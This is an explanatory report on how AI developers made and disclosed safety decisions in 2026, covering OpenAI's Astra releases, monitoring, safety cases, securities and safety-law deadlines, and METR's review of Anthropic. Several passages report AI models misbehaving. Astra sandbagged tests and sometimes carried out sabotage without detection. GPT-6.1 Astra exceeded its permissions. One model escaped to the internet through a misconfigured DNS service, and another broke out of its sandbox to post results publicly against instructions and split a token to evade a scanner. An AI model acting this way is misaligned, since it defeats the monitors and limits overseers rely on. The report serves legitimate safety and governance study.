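The new condition will rarely apply in a close race, because no developer has a significant lead. If every developer adopted it, each could cite the others as a reason to continue, and none would stop. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it is ahead. The company has still paused some of its work since February, despite dropping the pledge, but outsiders can no longer point to a rule that would have required it to.

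| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Plausible chance of crossing a threshold | A new model; a fixed interval for the Risk Report | A model reaches an alert threshold |
| Capability finding | Capabilities Report | System card | Tests for critical capability levels |
| Safeguard finding | Safeguards Report | Risk Report | Response plan and safety case |
| Approval | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 version) | One or more company councils |
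| Standard | Risk "sufficiently" minimized | An argument about absolute risk | Risk at "manageable levels" |
| Competitors | May justify weaker safeguards, on conditions | A close competitor removes the reason to pause | May affect whether it adopts its protocols |
| Publication | System card | System card and Risk Report | Model card and a separate safety report |

### Astra, from August 7 to September 3

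On the evening of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level of cybersecurity ability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI announced the finding the next day. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gave the definition and reported strong performance in preliminary tests but included no scores, so outsiders had to rely on the company's word. People who suspect AI companies of doom marketing could add that the announcement advertised the model.

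OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. Its framework prescribes a broader halt at the Critical level. OpenAI has treated other models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, which weakens any reply that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical. It could also reply that it had now specified the safeguards it needed, but its framework contained no Critical standard against which anyone could check them. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model got this far, but on August 18 the update was still only planned.

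OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that day, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. In a later post, OpenAI said the pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part. The break-in, not the Astra finding, led OpenAI to stop the training, though the finding then raised the requirements for resuming some of it.

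The August 18 post described OpenAI's new monitoring, in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. That much computing power suggests OpenAI is serious about monitoring, but the post gave no figures on how often the system caught bad behavior.

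On August 28, OpenAI restarted the large run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later, says that the new safety and security requirements were in place by the restart, but offers no separate evidence that the training environment met them. The restart had less public evidence to support it than any other step, although it led directly to more capable models.

In the same post, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and, for the first time, gave results. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a newer set of 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out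 of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. This is strong evidence for the capability finding, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to want a different result.

The evidence on safeguards was weaker. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker with ten tries would have about a 59% chance of getting past the model itself, so stopping attacks depends heavily on the filters around it. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

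OpenAI concluded in the same post that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, while a new round of red-teaming, in which testers try to break the safeguards, was still under way. The company had warned on August 7 that Astra might be Critical, but it published the test results, the confirmed designation and its conclusion about the safeguards two days before the release. That left outsiders very little time to question the conclusion.

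### The release and its conditions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, with restrictions. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, ordinary users could use it to review code for security but not to create exploits. OpenAI planned to let trusted users do more advanced work later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could also interrupt harmless tasks. For customers using the model through their own software, a flagged task would stop.

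OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, is harder to monitor than Sol's. This complicates the decision because OpenAI relies partly on monitors that read that reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could fail tests on purpose without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. The framework OpenAI wrote for regulators treats the ability to evade such monitoring "reliably" as one mark of the middle tier for loss of control, so Astra's tier depends on how often a model must succeed to count as reliable.

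OpenAI answered that Astra is better behaved, so the monitors have less to catch. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. It also evaded the monitors mostly when testers asked it to. These points are reasonable, but a drop in flags is less reassuring when the model has become better at avoiding them. OpenAI did not publish an estimate of how much its case would weaken if the monitors missed, say, half of what they were meant to catch.

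Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to stress that seeing no failures in its tests did not show that the model was reliable in every setting. It also explained the relationship between Astra's training and the test that tempted models to attack nearby systems. Both points bear on the release decision, so the first version should have included them.

### Why GPT-6.1 Astra stayed inside

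OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On September 28, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the plan because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, confirmed that OpenAI was holding the model back until it met the company's safety standards.

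The two decisions depended on different parts of the argument. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI accepted that the model was dangerous and argued that alignment, monitoring and restricted access compensated for the danger. With its successor, the alignment part appears to have failed. OpenAI's framework lists several claims a developer could make about a model that might misbehave, including that it lacks the ability to act alone, that it follows instructions, and that people and other AI systems watch it closely enough. A developer can't make the first claim about a model as capable as Astra. If such a model also oversteps its permissions, and the monitors can't be relied on to notice, the developer has little left to support the case.

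OpenAI has published much more about the release than about the refusal. It has not said how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its permissions, what rate would have been acceptable, or whether GPT-6 Astra would have passed the same test. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been worse than its predecessor, or OpenAI may have raised its standard. Either way, publishing the failed result would be useful to outsiders, because developers almost never say which score would stop a release.

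### Deciding before training

A review before release comes too late for some dangers. The July incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic all happened during tests. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026), published the same month, describes failures that OpenAI had not anticipated in its tests, in a model that only its own staff were using. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access. It now requires Astra models to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company.

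OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, proposes moving the decision earlier still, by requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability brings behavior that is hard to predict. Buhl and colleagues had already counted training and fine-tuning among the work a safety case could support.

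According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the main technical proposals are:

- cleaning training data and penalizing models that cheat on tasks;
- tracking whether models recognize tests, with limits that would block a run;
- keeping automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning, so that it doesn't learn to make the reasoning look good;
- using partly trained models to attack the test environment and find its gaps;
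- storing transcripts so that nobody, including the model, can alter them.

Under OpenAI's proposal, several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the training run. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, lists the reviewers as the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

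A case for training is harder to make than a case for release, because the finished model doesn't exist yet. The developer can't show that the model lacks a dangerous ability or behaves well, so the argument must rest mainly on containment and monitoring. Both had recently shown weaknesses. On September 20, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a model in training used a misconfigured DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses, to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

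OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This shortens only the last part of the delay, because by the response times OpenAI gave in August, up to an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and a decision to pause.

The guidelines also cover reinforcement learning but not pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. A developer would have to decide at that stage what dangerous material to leave out, which is the example the York group gave when it argued that AI safety cases start too late. The guidelines don't cover deployment either, although OpenAI's November post describes a separate safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. In that post, the company says its findings "may" go to the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under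 its older framework every report on a covered model goes there.

### Whether a company can rule against itself

Companies that judge their own safety cases have a strong reason to find in their own favor. Suppose a delay would cost a company $300 million and remove a 0.01% chance of a disaster that does $5 trillion of damage. The delay would prevent an expected $500 million of damage to the world, which is more than it costs, so it should happen. But a company worth $1.5 trillion can lose no more than that, so the delay would reduce its own expected loss by only $150 million. Managers who honestly maximized the value of the company would release the model without the delay. These figures are invented, but the conflict arises whenever a disaster could cost more than the company is worth.

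*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 version, objected that the framework treated decisions to proceed and to halt alike and gave nobody a veto. It argued that all four groups in the process should be able to stop a risky deployment. OpenAI's September guidelines partly meet this demand by providing three vetoes over training runs. But the people who hold them work for the leadership that wants the model, and they see much the same evidence, so their vetoes offer less protection than those of three independent judges would.

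The pauses of 2026 are the best evidence on the other side.

| What stopped | Reason | How long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff access to a long-running OpenAI model | Failures in internal use | Until OpenAI added safeguards |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models | The Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks; longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Its review of safeguards after the July break-ins | Several weeks |
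| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | A model's escape to the internet | 11 days |
| Anthropic's pretraining of new models | Defenses against theft | Six weeks |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal alignment tests | Not released by November 18 |

These expensive pauses disprove the strongest version of the objection, that a company will never stop. But four of the six came after something had gone wrong. Anthropic delayed pretraining as a precaution, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company told TechCrunch the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. Only the GPT-6.1 Astra decision clearly shows a company keeping a finished model off the market because of its own tests. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so holding back an improved version cost it less than holding back its only flagship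 would have.

Most of the other pauses affected research, and companies kept releasing products. In September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. On September 29, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card covering "dots", always-on agents powered by the same model. OpenAI's training was probably still on hold at the time.

Staff usually fix or abandon a model they expect to fail before it reaches the final review, so a long list of releases doesn't prove that the reviews are a formality. If only one in 20 of the models that get that far deserves rejection, a strict reviewer approves 19 and a reviewer who approves everything approves 20, and outsiders will struggle to tell them apart. It would help to know how often a review delayed a release or changed its terms. The review of GPT-6 Astra did both, which suggests that the argument affected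 how OpenAI released the model more than whether it did.

OpenAI's head of global affairs acknowledged in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and called for mandatory national requirements. He also wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard.

OpenAI has since said that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, responded by proposing common capability limits. Before a model passed each limit, its developer would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist admits that perplexity figures are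 hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't check the ones OpenAI has published. The proposal also doesn't settle who would enforce the limits. For the first limit, OpenAI suggests judging safeguards mainly by how well people can monitor the model, and GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

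## When a published risk statement must be revised

Some of what a developer learns about a model after releasing it will contradict what the developer has published. Suppose a company announces in June that none of its models has ever broken into an outside system. If one had done so in April, the statement was false when made, even if nobody at the company knew. If the first break-in happens in August, the statement was true when made but is now out of date. American courts generally agree that a company must correct the first kind of statement, but they have disagreed since the 1980s about whether it must update the second.

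### Correcting a statement that was false when made

American companies don't have to publish important news as soon as they have it. In the case behind the Seventh Circuit's *Gallagher v. Abbott Laboratories* (2001), Abbott, a medical company, filed its annual report on March 9, 1999. Eight days later, the Food and Drug Administration sent it a letter threatening severe consequences over quality control. Abbott said nothing official about the dispute until late September, and in November it agreed to pay a $100 million fine and withdraw 125 products. Shareholders argued that Abbott should have corrected the annual report. The court replied that the report had been correct on March 9 and that Abbott could not have described a letter the agency had not yet written.

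The court illustrated the difference with invented figures. A company that reported income of $500 million for last year, when it had earned $400 million, must correct the error, but a company that forecast a quarterly profit of $125 million and then earned $100 million has nothing to correct.

In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine Company, Inc* (1995), the Seventh Circuit said that a company must correct a statement within a reasonable time if it turns out to have been false when made. Cummins had said that its new engines "were coming down on their cost curves" while the cost of repairing them under warranty was rising. If "cost curves" included warranty costs, the statement may have been false from the start, so the court let that part of the case continue.

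Forecasts can also need correcting if they rest on a factual mistake. *The Duties to Correct and Update* (Mendelsohn and Brush, 2015), a survey of the case law, cites an example from Samuel Alito, then an appeals court judge, of a company that discovers it misread vital data behind its forecast. Many AI risk judgments also rest on factual claims that could be mistaken. For example, Anthropic's conclusion about sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 relied partly on a claim about how the company had trained the model. If that claim was wrong, the case for a correction is strong, regardless of how the model has behaved since.

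Courts are less willing to require a correction when the original statement was vague or the new information is unreliable. Mendelsohn and Brush describe a health care company that had publicly endorsed earnings estimates which an internal memo then cast doubt on. The court held that companies need not disclose tentative internal estimates. By the same reasoning, a developer could probably wait to revise its risk statement while its staff tried to reproduce one alarming test result. A vague statement such as "the risk is low" would also be harder to call incorrect than a specific one such as "four models entered outside systems", which gives companies another reason to prefer vague statements.

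### The disputed duty to update

Polaroid launched an instant movie camera, Polavision, in 1978, and it sold badly. In early November the company reported that Polavision was weighing on its earnings. Later that month it told the manufacturer to halt production, without telling investors. In *Backman v. Polaroid Corporation* (1990), the full First Circuit overturned a jury verdict for the shareholders because the November statement had been accurate and remained so. But the court added that in special circumstances a company might have to say more, if its statement had a "forward intent and connotation upon which parties may be expected to rely".

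Other courts have tried to define those circumstances. In *Burlington Coat Factory Securities Litigation* (1997), the Third Circuit considered an executive's statement that he was comfortable with analysts' forecasts of $1.20 to $1.30 a share. The court asked whether such a statement remained "alive" in investors' minds as a continuing promise. It held that an ordinary earnings forecast does not, but that an announcement of a fundamental change, such as a merger, might.

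The Second Circuit's *In re Time Warner Inc. Securities Litigation* (1993) involved a company that had said it was looking for partners to help with its debts. As Mendelsohn and Brush explain, the court held that Time Warner did not have to report how the talks were going. But the company might have had to disclose that it was also seriously considering a share issue that would dilute existing shareholders, because investors had heard only about the search for partners.

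The Seventh Circuit rejects the duty to update altogether. It reasoned in *Stransky* that the SEC's antifraud rule judges a statement by the circumstances in which the speaker made it, so later events cannot make it fraudulent. No securities law expressly codifies such a duty, according to a law review note, *Updating the Duty to Update*. The 1995 law that protects forward-looking statements states that it does not create one, as JD Supra's *Does The SEC Have A Duty To Correct Its Cybersecurity Statement?* notes. The same article describes an SEC statement on cybersecurity that cites *Backman* for the duty and, in the same footnote, the Seventh Circuit cases against it.

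The best argument against a duty to update is that it would make companies' statements vaguer. The Third Circuit feared that if companies had to keep every forecast current, they would publish only "vague expressions of hope and optimism". An AI developer that had to revise "a 0.5% chance a year" after every experiment would soon go back to calling the risk "low".

Everyone knows that an earnings forecast expires when the quarter ends. But a claim that a model is safe enough to sell supports a decision that the developer in effect renews every day it keeps the model on sale, so readers have much better reason to treat that claim as still current. No court has ruled on this, and a judge might answer that investors expect risk judgments to change as quickly as the technology does.

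### When silence ends

The disagreement matters less once a company must file its next report, because repeating an old statement counts as making a new one. Alphabet told investors in April 2018, and again in July, that its risk factors had not materially changed, although it knew about the flaw in Google+. In *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021), the Ninth Circuit judged both reports by what the company knew when it filed them. The court distinguished an earlier case against Tesla, which had warned of production problems but also acknowledged that it already had some. A company can therefore be liable for reporting "no material changes" in July even if it would not have been liable for staying silent in May.

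Courts also differ on whether a company must disclose that an event named in its risk factors has happened. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Putative Securities Class Action* (2017) reports that the Third Circuit did not require Globus Medical, which makes surgical implants, to disclose such an event when the risk itself had not materialized. An AI company could use that reasoning to withhold news of an escape that had not yet lost it any business. The Ninth Circuit, which covers Anthropic's headquarters, took a stricter view in the Facebook case.

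### The securities timetable after Anthropic's listing

Before a registration statement takes effect, a company revises it by filing amendments. Anthropic filed one as late as November 17 and announced the next day that the registration was effective. A prospectus must still be accurate when the company later uses it to sell shares, as the Seventh Circuit noted in *Gallagher*. Dealers generally have to supply a newly listed company's prospectus for 25 days, which takes Anthropic to about December 13. If something important changed during that time, Anthropic would have to issue a supplement.

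A long gap follows before the next scheduled report. A newly listed company has 90 days after its financial year ends to file its first annual report, so Anthropic's is due by March 31, 2027. Its prospectus already covered the third quarter and the annual report will cover the fourth, so its first quarterly report isn't due until mid-May.

A listed company must file a Form 8-K, usually within four business days, after certain events, such as the departure of its chief executive or the end of a major contract. The SEC's list has no item for a model that crosses a capability threshold or fails a safety test, but a company can report either voluntarily under "other events".

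Item 1.05, which covers material cybersecurity incidents, is the closest to AI safety. The four days start when the company decides the incident is material, and it must decide without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. If Anthropic concluded on Friday, December 4, that a theft of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) was material, it would have to file by Thursday, December 10. If it didn't yet know the full impact, it would have to say so and amend the form later. The US Attorney General can allow a delay if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

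Item 1.05 covers incidents that endanger a company's own systems or the information in them. If Claude broke into someone else's network and left Anthropic's systems unharmed, Item 1.05 probably wouldn't cover the incident for Anthropic. The victim would have to file if it was a listed company and the damage was material to it. An agent that exceeded its permissions inside Anthropic and altered the company's own files might well count, though the SEC wrote the rule with human intruders in mind.

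On November 2, Anthropic added a sentence to its prospectus saying that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Under these rules, its duty to revise that statement would depend partly on when it met the definition. If it did so on December 1, it would probably have to supplement the prospectus. If it did so on January 15, no Form 8-K item would clearly apply, and 75 days could pass before the annual report was due. The Seventh Circuit would find no duty to disclose in that time, but the Third Circuit might if it thought AI taking over much of the company's research was as fundamental a change as a merger, which seems a fair comparison. Anthropic would have to revise the statement in the annual report due March 31, because Alphabet and Facebook were sued for repeating "may" about something that had already happened.

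Two other rules could force Anthropic to disclose the news sooner. It could not sell or buy back its own shares while keeping material information secret, and if it intentionally told one large investor, it would have to tell the public at the same time.

### Deadlines in safety law

Safety laws set their own deadlines, most of which run from the day a developer discovers a problem. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

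| Rule | What sets it off | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Material change to the frontier framework | Publish it, with reasons, within 30 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code | The reasons for accepting a model's risk no longer hold | A reasonable time, or before release if the developer's own change is the cause |
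| EU Code | The model is among the developer's most capable | Every six months, with exceptions |
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | The company decides a cyber incident is material | 4 business days |

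The European Code comes closest to a general duty to update. A developer must revise its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to think that its justification for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. Those grounds could include further training, new tools, a serious incident, evidence that its tests were unreliable, or a condition under which the developer had said its justification would fail. After a serious incident, the developer must send progress reports at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

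OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework states the six-month rule a little more loosely than the Code. OpenAI promises to "determine whether to update" the report every six months, whereas the Code calls for an updated report unless an exception applies. The exceptions are broad. OpenAI will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. A company that releases a new flagship every few months may therefore rarely have to update the report on an old one, even though many customers still use it.

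The framework also provides for lighter evaluations between full assessments, for example when OpenAI releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risk has changed. OpenAI will review the framework at least once a year and publish material changes, with reasons, in a changelog within 30 days.

California's SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a new or substantially modified model, but not when a developer finds a mistake in an old report. The act does forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't specify whether a company "makes" such a statement by leaving one on its website after learning that it is false.

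### Safety cases with built-in alarms

Legal deadlines set when a company must report a change, but someone has to notice the change first. In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues identified when and how to update a safety case after deployment as an open research question. Two months later, Cârlan and colleagues proposed an answer in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, borrowing from work on self-driving cars.

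Cârlan and colleagues attach measurements, called safety performance indicators, to particular claims in the safety case. When a measurement passes its set limit, the claim it supports and every higher claim that depends on it are in doubt. Because the parts of the argument are formally linked, software can flag the affected claims, and people then decide whether to find new evidence, change the safeguards or withdraw the model. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the method on the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues.

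The indicator for the claim that a test environment has no route to the internet could be the number of successful outside connections, with a limit of zero. This indicator would have flagged the open network behind Anthropic's July incidents as soon as a model used it.

Most claims are harder to track. Suppose a developer claims that its monitor catches 90% of serious misbehavior. Each month, it plants 100 fake incidents and raises an alarm if the monitor catches fewer than 85. If the true rate falls to 80%, the monthly test has about an 87% chance of raising the alarm. But even if the rate stays at 90%, there is a 4% chance of a false alarm each month, and about a 39% chance of at least one over a year. A lower threshold would cause fewer false alarms, but a real decline could go unnoticed for longer. The developer should choose the threshold in advance, because after an alarm there will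 be pressure to explain it away.

An indicator can only monitor a written claim, so it can't catch a hazard that is missing from the safety case. The method also helps the public only if the company links its internal claims to its published ones. A useful system would flag an internal claim and the published statement it supports at the same time, such as "the risk is low" on page 12 of a system card.

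### How long three disclosures took

Three cases from 2026 show which steps take up the time. The first is the Hugging Face attack, whose dates come from Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's later technical report. The second is an AI agent's access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The third is OpenAI's account of the long-running model whose failures the company's tests had missed.

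| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Long-running model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event | July 11–13 | June | Not dated |
| Came to light | July 16 at Hugging Face; July 20 at OpenAI | August | Not dated |
| Public account | July 16 by Hugging Face; July by OpenAI; full report August 26 | September 10 | July 20 |
| From event to discovery | 7 to 9 days at OpenAI | 32 to 91 days | Unknown |
| From discovery to publication | Up to 11 days; 37 for the full report | 10 to 40 days | More than "several weeks" |

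OpenAI took at least a week to find out that its agents were probably behind the Hugging Face attack, and by then the victim had gone public. It then acted fairly quickly. For comparison, it would have had until July 23 under New York's 72-hour limit, July 25 under the European limit for a serious cybersecurity breach, and August 4 under California's 15-day limit. California's definition probably didn't cover the attack, since nobody was hurt.

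In the Medicare case, the uncertainty in the dates matters less than it seems, because even on the most favorable assumptions, 72 days passed between the event and the public account. No reporting deadline could have shortened the first 32 of those days, because nobody yet knew there was something to report.

A company that checks its logs every 90 days will discover an incident after 45 days on average, assuming the check finds it. Checking every 30 days would bring the report forward by 30 days on average, while cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 3 would bring it forward by at most 12. Lawmakers have concentrated on the deadline, but requiring companies to check their logs regularly would often achieve more. It would also remove an incentive to check less often, since under the present rules a company that does so reports later without breaking any deadline.

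The long-running model is the hardest to assign a date to, although one of its failures happened in public. Staff had told it to post the results of a programming benchmark only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already copied the technique. One later entry came from Claude Opus 4.7, which credited OpenAI's model.

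Anyone could see what the model had produced, but only OpenAI knew that it had broken out to publish it. In another case, the model split an access token into two pieces so that a security scanner would not recognize it. OpenAI had restored limited access several weeks before it published anything. In its post, OpenAI says that in replays of past failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and that those they missed were of low severity. That rating seems too low for one of the missed actions, a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine if the command had not timed out.

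### Revising a system card

System cards have no equivalent of the amendment rules for a prospectus, so each developer chooses how visible to make its changes. In the dated changelog of its Claude Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic recorded that it had corrected its description of an earlier promise. OpenAI added its warning about the limits of Astra's tests six days after releasing the model. Both companies let readers see that they had made a change and when, which also lets critics ask why the first version was wrong.

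Changing a risk rating requires more care than changing the wording around it. Anthropic's published documents give Claude Fable 5 risk ratings of both "very low" and "low", which readers can understand only if a note gives the old rating, the new one, the date and the reason for the change. The reason matters most because it shows whether the change is a correction or an update. Finding an error in the original assessment casts doubt on the release decision, but learning later that the methods were weaker than believed may not. Calling a changed threshold a clarification, as Anthropic did with its rule on novel weapons, obscures this difference.

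Silent edits are worse because only someone who saved the old version can detect them. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had removed a page from its website about its voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had noticed the change. Anthropic later said it still stood by the commitments, which made the removal look careless rather than sinister, but a one-line notice would have prevented the suspicion.

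Developers could avoid most of these problems by keeping every old version online with its date. They should also say whether a corrected result would have changed the release decision, because a wrongly scored weapons test can look as minor in a changelog as a typo in a table.

### Early and uncertain, or late and complete

Companies have legitimate reasons to wait. The Seventh Circuit wrote, in a passage Mendelsohn and Brush quote, that "taking the time necessary to get things right is both proper and lawful". An early account of an AI incident may give the wrong number of victims or reveal a flaw before anyone has fixed it. Corrections also reach fewer people than first reports, so many people who read in July that three Claude models had broken into outside systems will never learn that the count rose to four.

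Much of this is a reason to publish a short first notice rather than stay silent. Form 8-K and the European Code both allow a company to report what it knows, admit what it doesn't and add the rest later. OpenAI did something similar with Astra. It said on August 7 that it could not rule out the Critical level, and published test results 25 days later. The first notice had no scores, but without it outsiders would have had no warning until the results came out.

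An AI company should warn possible victims of a break-in before it tells the public, and on much weaker evidence. Most of the organizations in Anthropic's July report had not noticed the break-ins themselves. A company that might have an intruder needs to change its passwords immediately, even if the warning later proves mistaken.

Competing developers also need early notice, because they may have the same problem without knowing it. Anthropic began reviewing its logs only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had known for weeks before that attack that a persistent model could escape a sandbox. If it had published even a paragraph about this in June, Anthropic might have searched its logs a month sooner.

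## Who checks the statements and what happens when they are false

A timely notice helps only if it is true, and the company that writes it usually also holds any evidence that it is false. In 2026, the officials who could impose penalties had seen much less of that evidence than the best-informed outsiders, who had no power to punish anyone.

### What METR found at Anthropic

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied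 a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

The public sentence was literally true, but only barely. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

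METR published that review on November 5 with a longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews, and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They estimated that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

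Outsiders could hardly have found the acceleration themselves. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, which finished training between July and October.

Readers still have to take much of the result on trust. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he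 argued that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. This reason is plausible, but a company could also give it to hide embarrassing information.

The finding is also relevant to Anthropic's statement to investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. In a comment Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR interpreted the study and Anthropic's policy as showing that the company had already met that definition.

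METR's estimates are too uncertain to show whether AI alone has doubled Anthropic's pace of progress, which the definition may require. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On that guess, if progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast, or 2.4 times at the top of the confidence interval. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its policy. Buyers in the offering have a claim under Section 11 only if "may imminently" was misleading on November 18.

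METR's work gave investors this information two weeks before the share sale. There is no published case of an outside reviewer stopping a release. The halts in 2026 followed incidents, security concerns or the companies' own tests. METR reviewed the safety case for Claude Opus 4.6 after customers had started using the model.

### Access, independence and the power to publish

| Checker | What it can see | Who pays | What it can publish |
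| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Underwriters | Company records and executives, before a share sale | The company, from the proceeds | Nothing separate; they stand behind the prospectus |
| Financial auditor | The accounts and the records behind them | The company | An opinion on the accounts |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk staff see | Donors | Its findings, with redactions |
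| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Material chosen for each assessment | Varies | Reports, under terms that differ by assessor |
| UK AI Security Institute | What developers agree to share | The British government | Selected test results |
| EU AI Office | Whatever documents and model access it demands | The EU | Little, because it must protect trade secrets |

Underwriters and financial auditors risk the most if they get something wrong, but they aren't equipped to test a model. An auditor's opinion doesn't cover the risk factors, though underwriters do have to investigate them. A bank worried about the sentence on accelerated progress could at least have read METR's study.

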